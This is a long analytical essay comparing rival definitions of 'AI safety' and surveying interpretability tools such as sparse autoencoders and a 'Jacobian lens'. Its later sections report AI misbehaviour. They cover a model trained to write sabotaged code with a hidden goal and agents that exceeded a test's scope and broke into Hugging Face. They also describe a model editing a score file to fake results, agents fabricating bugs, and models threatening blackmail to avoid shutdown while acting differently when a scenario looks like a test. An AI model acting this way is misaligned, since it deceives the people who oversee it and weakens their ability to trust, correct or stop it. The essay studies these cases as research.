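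Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk includes more than death. People who worry about it also fear that humanity could survive but lose the ability to govern itself or make a worthwhile future. That is a new kind of harm by the standards of safety science, so Fearnley and Habli's classification works for the loss of human control. It works less well for extinction, which differs from the usual concerns of safety science more in the evidence available than in the kind of harm. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of past failures, but no such records exist for superintelligent systems.

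Khlaaf and Myers West are much harsher about the change. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the engineers' vocabulary while removing its meaning. Their examples include "red-teaming", which in AI usually means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. People who complain that bias researchers have diluted "AI safety" therefore face a similar complaint from safety engineers.

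Still, the engineering tradition does not clearly exclude bias. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as drawing on conventional safety science, even though the Blueprint treats discrimination as a safety issue. Fearnley and Habli say only that the discipline treated injustice as a secondary concern, if at all. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure on safety engineers from governments and researchers who consider the focus on physical harm necessary but insufficient.

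### What a wider word brings and costs

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the wider meaning is progress, but they list two benefits. First, people who assess a system will look at more of what it does. An assessor who checks only a model's training data and design may miss harms that depend on who uses it and where. Second, assessors can see how risks interact, and how protecting people from one harm may expose them to another.

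The other benefit concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the practice more than sixty years ago, and it is now common in transport and energy. Fearnley and Habli expect a broader definition of "safety" to make people more precise, because if the word can mean many things, the writer has to state which harms the case covers, who might suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

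That will happen only if somebody insists on a written case. Nobody requires one from a politician or company that uses "AI safety" in a speech, and critics expect the vagueness to do harm there. It is also unclear what a safety case for the bank's loan model would look like. Starr could compare deaths from nuclear power with deaths from everyday life, but people disagree about how to measure unfairness in lending and how much of it is acceptable. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked fellow safety engineers whether they could realistically extend their work to such intangible harms.

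Fearnley and Habli put disputes within the field first among the costs. They cite Albergotti and Tasioulas on the risk that including too many social goals could overload the discipline and make the concept too vague to use. They find that including existential risk has also been divisive, because some researchers working on safe AI do not want to be associated with effective altruism. They also mention safetywashing, which becomes easier when people confuse safety with other good properties of a model. Their evidence is mostly complaints from researchers and journalists, which show that there is a dispute but not how much useful work it has prevented.

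They conclude that a definition can be too broad to guide anyone, or tied so closely to traditional engineering that it leaves out serious harm from AI. They ask researchers and officials to state which meaning they are using, much as Aguirre advises.

### Three conceptions of the field

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, takes a side in this dispute. It compares three conceptions of AI safety using conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which meaning of a word would best serve its purposes, whatever the word means now.

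Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it applies methods such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Some actual research projects therefore count as AI safety under one conception but not another.

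| Research project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a bank's model for racial bias | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |
| Working out whether future systems would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing whether a current model withstands hostile inputs | Yes | Only as a step towards safer future systems | Yes |
| Designing licences for developers of very large models | Yes | If the aim is to prevent catastrophe | No |

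Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that many act on a different one. Philosophers call the meaning people believe they use the manifest concept, and the meaning that guides their decisions the operative concept. For example, a laboratory might define safety as preventing all harm from AI but treat its work on privacy as something else.

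The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes some work. Suppose the bank has to explain its refusals so that applicants can contest them. If this is meant only to give each applicant justice after the event, and does nothing to prevent more wrong refusals, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not count it as AI safety. They would also exclude research on using AI to create new forms of political representation, because it tries to do good, and AI safety in their sense only prevents harm.

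They judge the three conceptions of AI safety by how well each explains why the field's typical projects belong together and how well it helps reduce the harm AI causes.

A definition of AI safety limited to catastrophic risks can make harms harder to explain. For example, a language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A researcher who studies only the bomb-making instructions, because they could lead to a catastrophe, may miss the common cause. Such a definition would also leave out many standard subjects, such as interpretability and training models on human preferences, which concern present systems and have no special link to catastrophe. The Engineering Conception instead leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reason to harm people.

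This argument is good against drawing a sharp line through technical research, but it is a weaker reason to include everything that reduces harm. The Catastrophic Conception also has a unifying aim, though a narrower one, and it can include research on present models if that research would help with future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that whether work counts as safety research would then depend on how the researcher describes it. Two teams could run nearly the same experiments, and only the one that wrote about future systems would count as doing safety. But the Safety Conception also depends on aims. If two teams trained a model to follow instructions better, one to prevent harm and the other to sell more subscriptions, only the first would be doing safety research.

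### Would the broad definition reduce more harm?

To judge which conception of AI safety would be most useful in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each guided by a different conception. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects solely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments consult experts for their knowledge of preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, the same rules apply only to catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, projects must use engineering methods. They conclude that the Safe Scenario would probably prevent the most harm, because the other two communities give low priority to some useful projects before anyone has judged their merits.

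With the same budget and the same correct ranking of options, a broadly defined field can never prevent less harm than a narrow one, because it can always choose the same work. Suppose each field has $10 million, and each million prevents 12 units of harm if spent on bias and 10 if spent on catastrophic risk. The broad field spends everything on bias and prevents 120 units, while the narrow field can fund only catastrophic risk work and prevents 100. If catastrophic risk work prevents 15 units per million instead, both fields spend everything on it and prevent 150.

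Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the fear that a broad field would neglect extinction by arguing that work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, it would still come first under the Safe Scenario. This is correct as far as it goes, but they assume that the definition doesn't affect the budget or the ranking, and the critics worry that it does.

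The attendee at the NAIAC meeting feared that contested issues would expose the whole field to partisan hostility. Suppose a legislature dislikes the work on bias and cuts the broad field's budget to $6 million. In the second case above, the broad field would prevent 90 units of harm and the narrow one 150. If bias work instead brings in supporters who raise the budget to $12 million, the broad field would prevent 180. Analysing the meaning of "AI safety" cannot show which of these will happen.

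Limited attention also affects the ranking. In the Safe Scenario, a government consults everyone who knows something useful about preventing harm. A real minister may have only an hour to meet three people, and her staff will probably invite whoever is best known under the label "AI safety". Albergotti doubted that any one profession could follow every effect of AI. His doubt doesn't arise in the Safe Scenario, because its members always know which project is best.

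Ranking projects by merit is also hard because researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) identifies the likelihood of out-of-control AI as one of the root disagreements between people who work on AI ethics and people who work on alignment. A reviewer who puts that likelihood at one in ten will favour very different projects from a reviewer who thinks it negligible, even if both try to prevent as much harm as possible. Whichever side has more reviewers in the merged field will largely set its priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic risks will turn out not to deserve priority. Someone who thinks the opposite therefore has a reason to want a separate field, even if she accepts that merit should decide.

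Work on present harm would have another advantage in the competition. One reason Harding and Kirk-Giannini give against defining the field by future systems is that researchers can do and assess technical work more easily on existing ones. But this also means that reviewers will see the benefits of present-day work more easily, and may rank it higher than it deserves. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* advises keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving prominence to risks that researchers can already measure and reduce, which may be sensible but also favors measurable work.

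Harding and Kirk-Giannini reasonably warn that in the Catastrophic Scenario, insiders would exclude researchers who do not share their outlook, and companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting regulation. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction makes a company's product seem powerful and can help it attract investors and staff. But the Safe Scenario contains no insiders, lobbyists or hostile legislators, so the comparison is between an ideal version of the broad field and a realistic version of the narrow one. If both fields are described realistically, the argument no longer shows which would prevent more harm.

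### Social harm and the meaning of catastrophe

Lazar and Nelson had already called for a sociotechnical approach in *Science* in July 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar presents their article as a case against narrow technical work. Lazar and Nelson also argue in it that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

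A person can accept the point about method without accepting the longer list of harms. Someone who cares only about extinction has good reason to do sociotechnical research on competition between AI companies, because a company in a race may skip its tests. An auditor can also study the bank's model with purely technical tools and never ask how the loan officers use its scores. In much of the dispute over broad and narrow safety, people confuse the choice of which harms to study with the choice of which methods to use.

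A 2023 essay in The Conversation drew on the wider approach to criticize alignment. Alignment researchers often aim to prevent human extinction, but the essay objected that a superintelligent system could meet that goal and still do immense harm, for example by serving an authoritarian government. It also objected that treating safety as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks matter, when public debate and democratic institutions should decide. Starr gave much the same reason for limiting the role of nuclear engineers.

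But the Safety Conception does not fully cover this position. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include distortions of the democratic process among the harms that AI safety should address, but they say that questions of power and legitimacy do not naturally fit the language of harm. In their sense, measuring how many voters believed an AI-generated lie is safety research, while asking whether a company has any right to set the rules of public speech probably is not, even though Lazar and Nelson care about both.

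In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro challenge the meaning of "catastrophic". They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, well-off man as representative of all humanity. Silva and Oduro think the narrow definition makes the same mistake, because it counts harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias. They consider racism catastrophic by any fair measure because it justified slavery and colonialism. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct all the other issues cease to matter.

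Tegmark's remark is true of extinction but does not show what to do about a small or uncertain chance of it. Silva and Oduro are also right that "very large scale" needs a definition. Starr observed that societies weigh harm in two ways and that democratic governments mix them. In one, a year of disability for one person counts as worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. Someone who reasons this way might also say that a hundred refusals do more damage when concentrated in one neighbourhood than when spread across a country. Silva and Oduro's argument is less convincing as a reason to treat AI-assisted discrimination and extinction as one kind of risk. Slavery was a catastrophe, but that does not show how much any particular AI system contributes to present-day racism. The danger of extinction would also remain even if the critics were right about who had neglected what.

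Silva and Oduro also repeat the charge that the AI safety movement descends intellectually from eugenics, the discredited project of improving the human population by controlling who has children. Bristow and colleagues offer a useful reply to such arguments, that a field can have objectionable origins and still develop in a valuable direction. They borrow a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls between a concept, such as justice, that nearly everyone accepts in the abstract, and the particular conceptions people form of it. Critics can reject one conception of AI safety, with its beliefs about humanity's destiny, without rejecting the concept.

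### One field or one team

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that conferences and journals publish research on social and catastrophic harm together. They also want researchers who study toxic language to follow developments in interpretability, and researchers who study AI deception to learn from work on misinformation.

Bristow and colleagues want co-operation too, but they suggest that organisations take all the concerns seriously while making different teams or departments responsible for different ones. Their main worry is that people will sort themselves into two hostile camps. They note that when the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, other researchers on the risks of AI complained that it neglected present harms.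 Yet both camps distrust technology companies and favour stronger regulation. Bristow and colleagues think the stereotypes become harder to believe when members of one camp publicly agree with the other.

Separate teams seem safer when the work differs as much as auditing for bias and predicting whether a system will resist shutdown. Fearnley and Habli also see value in keeping some boundaries, because boundaries help people decide who should prevent a harm and who must answer for it afterwards. A merger can also reduce one side's influence. Albergotti reported that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, though he did not say what happened to the group's work. The Safety Conception does not require a merger, since researchers can belong to one field and read each other's papers while working in different offices.

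### Replacing the word "safety"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, would rather drop the term "AI safety". He proposed this in a letter, *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, during the week of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng welcomed Vance's interest in the opportunities of AI but also wanted to stop harmful uses such as deepfake pornography, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive apps.

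Ng objected that "AI safety" implies that the technology itself is dangerous. He wrote that nobody talks about "laptop safety" because whether a laptop does harm depends on how its owner uses it. An airplane is different, since a badly built one is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Ng thinks AI is like the laptop, and he prefers "responsible AI" because it reminds people not to build harmful applications or use good ones badly.

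His airplane test is fair, but some AI systems fail it. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" breaks the vase while its owner is using it as intended. The bank's model discriminates when the bank uses it to assess loans, its intended purpose. Ng could answer that the robot and the loan model are applications, and he accepts that applications can be unsafe. The remaining dispute is whether a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone builds an application with it. People who fear that such a model might escape human control think it can, but Ng dismissed the fears discussed at the 2023 summit as science fiction. His choice of word therefore depends on a forecast about the technology, which his opponents reject.

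The term "responsible AI" would not do much about dilution either. Ng's own list of harms ranges from pornography to medicine, so supporters of "responsible AI" would have as much trouble knowing what they had supported as supporters of "AI safety" would.

Safety engineers have a further reason to distrust the proposal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous car design. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately software sorts cases into two groups.) The car industry used to present road safety as a matter of education and enforcement to improve drivers, and engineering to improve roads. This left out the design of the car, which the manufacturers controlled. Nader insisted on judging cars in the conditions in which people actually drove them. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, people should judge AI systems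 the same way and not confuse safety with "responsible use", because the two terms put the burden on different people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ng, who asked developers as well as users to behave responsibly. It applies better to his laptop analogy, which excuses the company that trains a general-purpose model from blame for what others build with it. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that "AI safety" should concentrate on current harms, especially to already disadvantaged people. Fearnley and Habli work from the same engineering tradition and classify much of that harm as an addition to it.

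## What a definition centred on interpretability and controllability would include

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three conceptions sort research by the harm it aims to prevent or by the engineering methods it uses. A definition centred on interpretability and controllability would instead count a project as AI safety if it helps people understand an AI system or keep it under their direction, whatever harm the researchers aim to prevent. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Controllability means that authorised people can direct, correct and stop a system.

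This definition does not seem to have a recognised author, and has to be assembled from writers who prioritise either interpretability or controllability. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* comes closest, since it lists both interpretability and the operator's ability to intervene during operation. But it only catalogues things that affect safety, and doesn't use them to decide which research belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* includes work on interpreting models alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and proposals for governing AI, and finds no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field.

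Control has the longer history, since I. J. Good welcomed a superhuman machine only on the condition that it be docile. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gives a recent version of the idea. Barak thinks an aligned system is one that complies with a written specification, even when someone is trying to trick it. Much of the work on interpretability comes from Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They present it as a contribution to AI safety and do not claim that it marks the field's limits.

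The definition would answer some of the complaints about dilution. Researchers could apply it without agreeing on how likely extinction is, or on whether a joke about religion does harm. It would also exclude most content moderation, which worried the attendee at the NAIAC meeting. Whether its limits are sensible depends on what interpretability and controllability involve in practice.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

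A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use. A person can't read these numbers directly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers suspect that a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. If the directions overlap slightly, the model can represent more concepts than the list has numbers.

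A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the activations into such patterns. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations *x* at one layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts.
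2. The encoder calculates a strength *fᵢ*(*x*) for each of a very large number of candidate features. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Each feature has its own direction *dᵢ*, and the reconstruction is *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*, where *b* is a constant.
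4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)‖*dᵢ*‖, as small as possible on average.

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. It includes the length ‖*dᵢ*‖ because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

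Suppose there were only two activations, (3, 1), every direction had length 1, and λ were 0.1. One feature pointing along the first number, at strength 3, rebuilds (3, 0). The squared error is 1 and the penalty is 0.3, for a loss of 1.3. Adding a second feature at strength 1 removes the error and raises the penalty to 0.4, so the loss falls to 0.4. If the activations were (3, 0.05), the second feature would remove an error of only 0.0025 and add 0.005 to the penalty, so training would leave it out. Training therefore produces a short list of features that account for most of the activations.

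The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

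Templeton and colleagues also found features for overt slurs, subtler bias, deception, power-seeking and the production of bioweapons. The same method thus found features relevant to both AI ethics and existential risk, which fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that harms of different sizes can have a common technical cause. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can have a feature for lying without actually lying.

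### Checking whether a feature does what its label says

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the name starts out as a guess. They test it by changing the feature's strength and checking whether the model's output changes as the name predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends keeping the original activations and adding only the change in strength multiplied by the feature's direction *dᵢ*. If researchers instead replace the activations with an edited reconstruction, they also discard whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and they cannot tell which change produced the effect.

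Even a clean edit to a model is limited evidence of how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer by activating a route through the network that the model had not been using, so the edit did not show how the model normally reached its answer. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that a model does not use a feature, because a model with two routes to the same answer may still give that answer after they remove the feature.

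Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the method finds the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The features that matter for safety could easily be among the rare ones, because a model seldom has reason to plan a deception.

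Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models, with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or near random values. These versions did about as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on whether the features had understandable meanings, and 0.73 against 0.72 on whether changing a feature edited the model precisely. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that autoencoders have found the concepts a model uses, though the experiment doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

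Sparse autoencoder features can also do worse than simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. They caution that the two methods edited different layers, so the features may not explain the gap.

### What researchers could read by July 2026

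*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that takes less computation, and applied it to several Claude models. For each layer, the method calculates how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averages the results over 1,000 prompts to produce a table of numbers, *J*. Multiplying an activation by *J*, then applying the step the model uses to choose its next word, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

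These words can reveal steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The same tool detected hidden goals that researchers had planted. Colleagues of Gurnee had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where the model's output could look unremarkable, the tool's list at the start of the response contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". An unmodified model's list contained nothing similar. The result is promising for detecting deception, but the researchers already knew the model had a hidden goal.

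The lens also misses a lot. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. It doesn't show how the model combines the concepts it lists. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

The most serious gap is that well-practised skills seem to bypass the part of the network that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for the language, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens might also miss a harmful behaviour if training had reinforced it often enough. Gurnee and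 colleagues therefore decline to claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring alignment.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains outside opinions that Anthropic invited. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reproduced the core findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B and found them convincing. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses during an audit. But he also expects it to miss some important things and raise many false alarms, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation. He added that almost no existing interpretability technique meets that standard.

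### Staying within scope

Controllability includes the ability to confine a system to approved tasks and computers, to correct its behaviour, and to stop it. Operators may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a system may stay within its approved limits but not change its behaviour when operators try to correct it, or it may accept correction but keep running after someone tells it to stop.

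In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the scope of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A definition of AI safety centred on control treats the breach as a core case even if nothing worse ever follows, whereas a definition limited to catastrophe treats it mainly as a warning about more powerful systems.

A model can also go beyond its assignment without breaking into anything. In one of Anthropic's examples, from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead of improving the system. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the Jacobian lens. This is reward hacking, much like the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. Anyone who checked only the score would have thought the work was done. One case doesn't show how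 often the model does this.

### Accepting correction

Developers correct a model mainly by training it further. Gurnee and colleagues tried an indirect form of this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. They interrupted the model during tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on good reflections, not on the tasks themselves.

They then tested it on 27 records of coding work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and created a fake one. The model had to summarise the work. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. On 100 role-playing scenarios with hidden deceptive instructions, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

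The researchers also checked why the first score had fallen. When they removed the patterns for words such as "honest" and "transparent" from the retrained model's activations, its score rose back to 0.22. Interpretability gave them evidence that the correction had worked for the reason they intended. But the model was not resisting the correction, so the tests show only that extra training can reduce dishonesty in one model. They do not show that a model with a goal of its own would fail to protect that goal from training.

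A model's outward agreement can also hide a conflict. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no correct answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opposite choice into the start of its response and let it continue. In 88% of cases the model argued for the choice it had earlier rejected. Immediately after the forced choice, however, the word "BUT" ranked high in the Jacobian lens, a sign of disagreement that did not appear in the text.

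### Stopping when told

An older Anthropic test places a model in the role of an email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, which looks like an improvement in controllability.

But Anthropic found that "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still processing the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns connected with being in a test and reran the scenario, the model now threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on the scenario looking artificial, in which case the test was weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a real shutdown.

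This experiment is the best argument for putting interpretability and controllability in the same definition, because the behavioural result was misleading and looking inside the model exposed the problem. It isn't conclusive, since Nanda warns that the lens gives only an approximate direction for each concept, and that removing or reversing one is likely to disturb other things too. Some of the blackmail could be a side effect of the intervention.

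A system that obeys every order to stop is still dangerous if nobody knows when to stop it. Barak argues for prioritising detection over prevention, and quotes a colleague who said that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. Monitoring what agents do therefore belongs under controllability, even though it doesn't require knowing a model's internal computations.

### Ten problems under three definitions

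The broad definition in the table is the Safety Conception, which covers any harm from AI. The severity definition is the Catastrophic Conception. The last column shows whether the problem is that people fail to understand or control an AI system.

| Problem | Broad | By severity | By interpretability and controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loans | Yes | No | Only work that traces the bias inside the model |
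| Lack of diversity in generated images | Only if it harms people | No | Only if the model ignores its instructions |
| Deepfakes | Yes | No | No, if the model does what its user asks |
| Bioweapon instructions | Yes | Yes | No, if the person in control wants them |
| Job loss | Yes | Only on a catastrophic scale | No |
| Privacy leaks | Yes | No | Only if the system reveals data against its instructions |
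| Chatbot harm to mental health | Yes | No | Only if the chatbot departs from its instructions |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | If it leads to harm | No | Research on its causes inside the model |
| Hidden goals | Yes | Yes, in powerful systems | Yes |
| Agents exceeding their scope | Yes | If the damage could be catastrophic | Yes |

The two narrow definitions differ most clearly on bioweapons. Suppose a terrorist group downloads a capable model, removes its restrictions and asks for help in making a pathogen. The model gives accurate instructions, stays on the task, accepts corrections and stops when asked. The group might also have excellent tools for reading the model's activations. Neither interpretability nor controllability has failed, but a great many people may die, so the severity definition includes this case.

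Some bioweapon cases would still count. If a company trains its model to refuse requests for help making bioweapons and a user tricks it into answering, the company has lost control of its model. But under this definition, that would be the same kind of failure as a user tricking a shop's chatbot into offering a discount. The number of possible deaths, which is why people worry about bioweapon requests, would not affect whether the work counted as AI safety.

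This result is awkward for people who want to narrow the field to protect work on catastrophe. The NAIAC attendee wanted to separate content moderation from work against bioweapons, but a definition centred on interpretability and controllability would exclude much of both. It would also include much work on trivial failures, because an agent that books the wrong meeting room has exceeded its scope too.

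A defender could repair the definition by adding the prevention of misuse, but misuse includes deepfakes and landlords using software to screen out tenants of a particular race, as well as bioweapons. To include bioweapons but not the others, the definition would need a rule about how severe the misuse has to be. It would then have two criteria, controllability for what AI systems do against their operators' wishes and severity for what people do with AI on purpose.

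The definition would also include some work on bias. A researcher who finds where a bank's model represents race would be doing AI safety, but an auditor who compares the bank's past decisions on similar applicants would not. Both are trying to stop the same unfair refusals, and the auditor may well succeed first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini objected that the Catastrophic Conception could classify two nearly identical experiments differently because of what their authors wrote about them. A definition centred on interpretability has the opposite fault, as it classifies two projects with the same purpose differently because they use different tools.

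Counting hallucination as a failure of control could dilute the concept again. People who deploy a chatbot want it to be accurate, so a false answer is in a sense a failure to direct it. If every such failure counts, the definition includes any bug in any AI product. To keep it narrow, its defenders would have to distinguish a system that cannot do what its operators want from one that does something else instead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the second kind and most hallucinations are probably the first, but researchers may not know which kind of failure they have until they look inside the model.

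### Whether interpretability is necessary

Barak's objection that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment" is often relevant to this half of the definition. He was not saying that interpretability is useless for safety, and he used "AI safety" to mean technical ways of preventing large-scale harm. He said at the start of the essay that he was stating his points in their strongest form, without caveats.

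He argues that control doesn't require full understanding, because people already control complicated things without it, using regulations and contracts for companies and technical specifications for software. He also suspects that the workings of AI systems are messy, so any description simple enough for a person to understand will be accurate in fewer than 99.999% of cases. He thinks that level of reliability matters more for control than understanding does.

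The comparison with software is weaker than it looks, because programmers can read an ordinary program's source code and test its parts separately, and nobody yet understands a large language model in that way. The comparison with companies is better, since a regulator cannot read an executive's mind and relies on records, inspections and penalties. But a company cannot easily tell a staged inspection from its normal business for months at a time, whereas the blackmail experiment suggests that a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Evidence from inside the model is most useful in such cases.

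Barak accepts something close to this. He thinks interpretability could serve as a diagnostic tool, for instance to check which of two training methods produces more deception, and he admits that he may be wrong and that it may prove necessary. His argument that it is not sufficient is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own tool, and finding a hidden goal in a model does not remove it.

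Interpretability can belong to AI safety even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the field's aims. Medicine includes radiology, although doctors cure many patients without X-rays and an X-ray can't heal a broken leg. But the objection shows that the two halves of the definition have different roles. Controllability is a goal, and interpretability is one way of pursuing it. If monitoring or better testing worked just as well, those methods would deserve the same place.

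Counting all interpretability research as safety research would also bring in work with little connection to harm. Gurnee and colleagues devote much of their paper to comparing Claude's activations with a theory of consciousness in the human brain. Interpretability researchers have also studied how a model keeps track of the length of a line of text. Such findings may help with safety later, as basic science often does, but they could equally help a company build a better product. Some researchers would define the field to exclude work that mainly increases what models can do. A more careful definition would include interpretability only where it helps people direct, correct or stop a system.

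### Who controls

Controllability means control by authorised people, but the definition does not say who authorises them. For example, if the bank wants its loan model to turn away applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a perfectly controllable model will do so every time. Those applicants would be better off if the bank could not direct the model so precisely.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents went beyond the scope OpenAI had set for the test. But Hugging Face had a right to enforce its own boundary, whatever OpenAI had approved. If OpenAI had ordered the attack, its agents would have been under control, and Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion. A usable definition therefore has to count an action as authorised only if the operator is entitled to approve it, and deciding what an operator is entitled to approve is a matter for law and politics.

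Barak admits that his view "leaves open the question of who writes the specification", and that someone could write one that tells an AI system to do as much harm as possible. He answers that the damage such a system can do depends on how powerful it is compared with the systems defending against it, so humanity can survive a hostile superintelligence as long as defenders command more resources than attackers. He gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons would have let it dominate the world two centuries ago, but which today is poor and isolated.

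That argument depends on the defenders being well behaved, and on there being several of them. It offers little reassurance if one company or government controls most of the computing power and writes the specification. Barak recognises this danger, and says that technical means alone cannot prevent AI from enabling mass surveillance or strengthening authoritarian governments. The 2023 essay in The Conversation made a similar complaint about alignment, that a system could satisfy safety researchers while serving a dictator.

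A controllable system also could not disobey for good reasons. Barak's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not treat it as an attack. An AI system that always followed its specification could not have made that decision. Barak accepts this drawback because he would rather have people write the rules and decide when to break them. Where the rules are unclear, he wants AI systems to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. This would give ordinary moral judgement some influence, although the developer would still choose whose judgement the system imitates.

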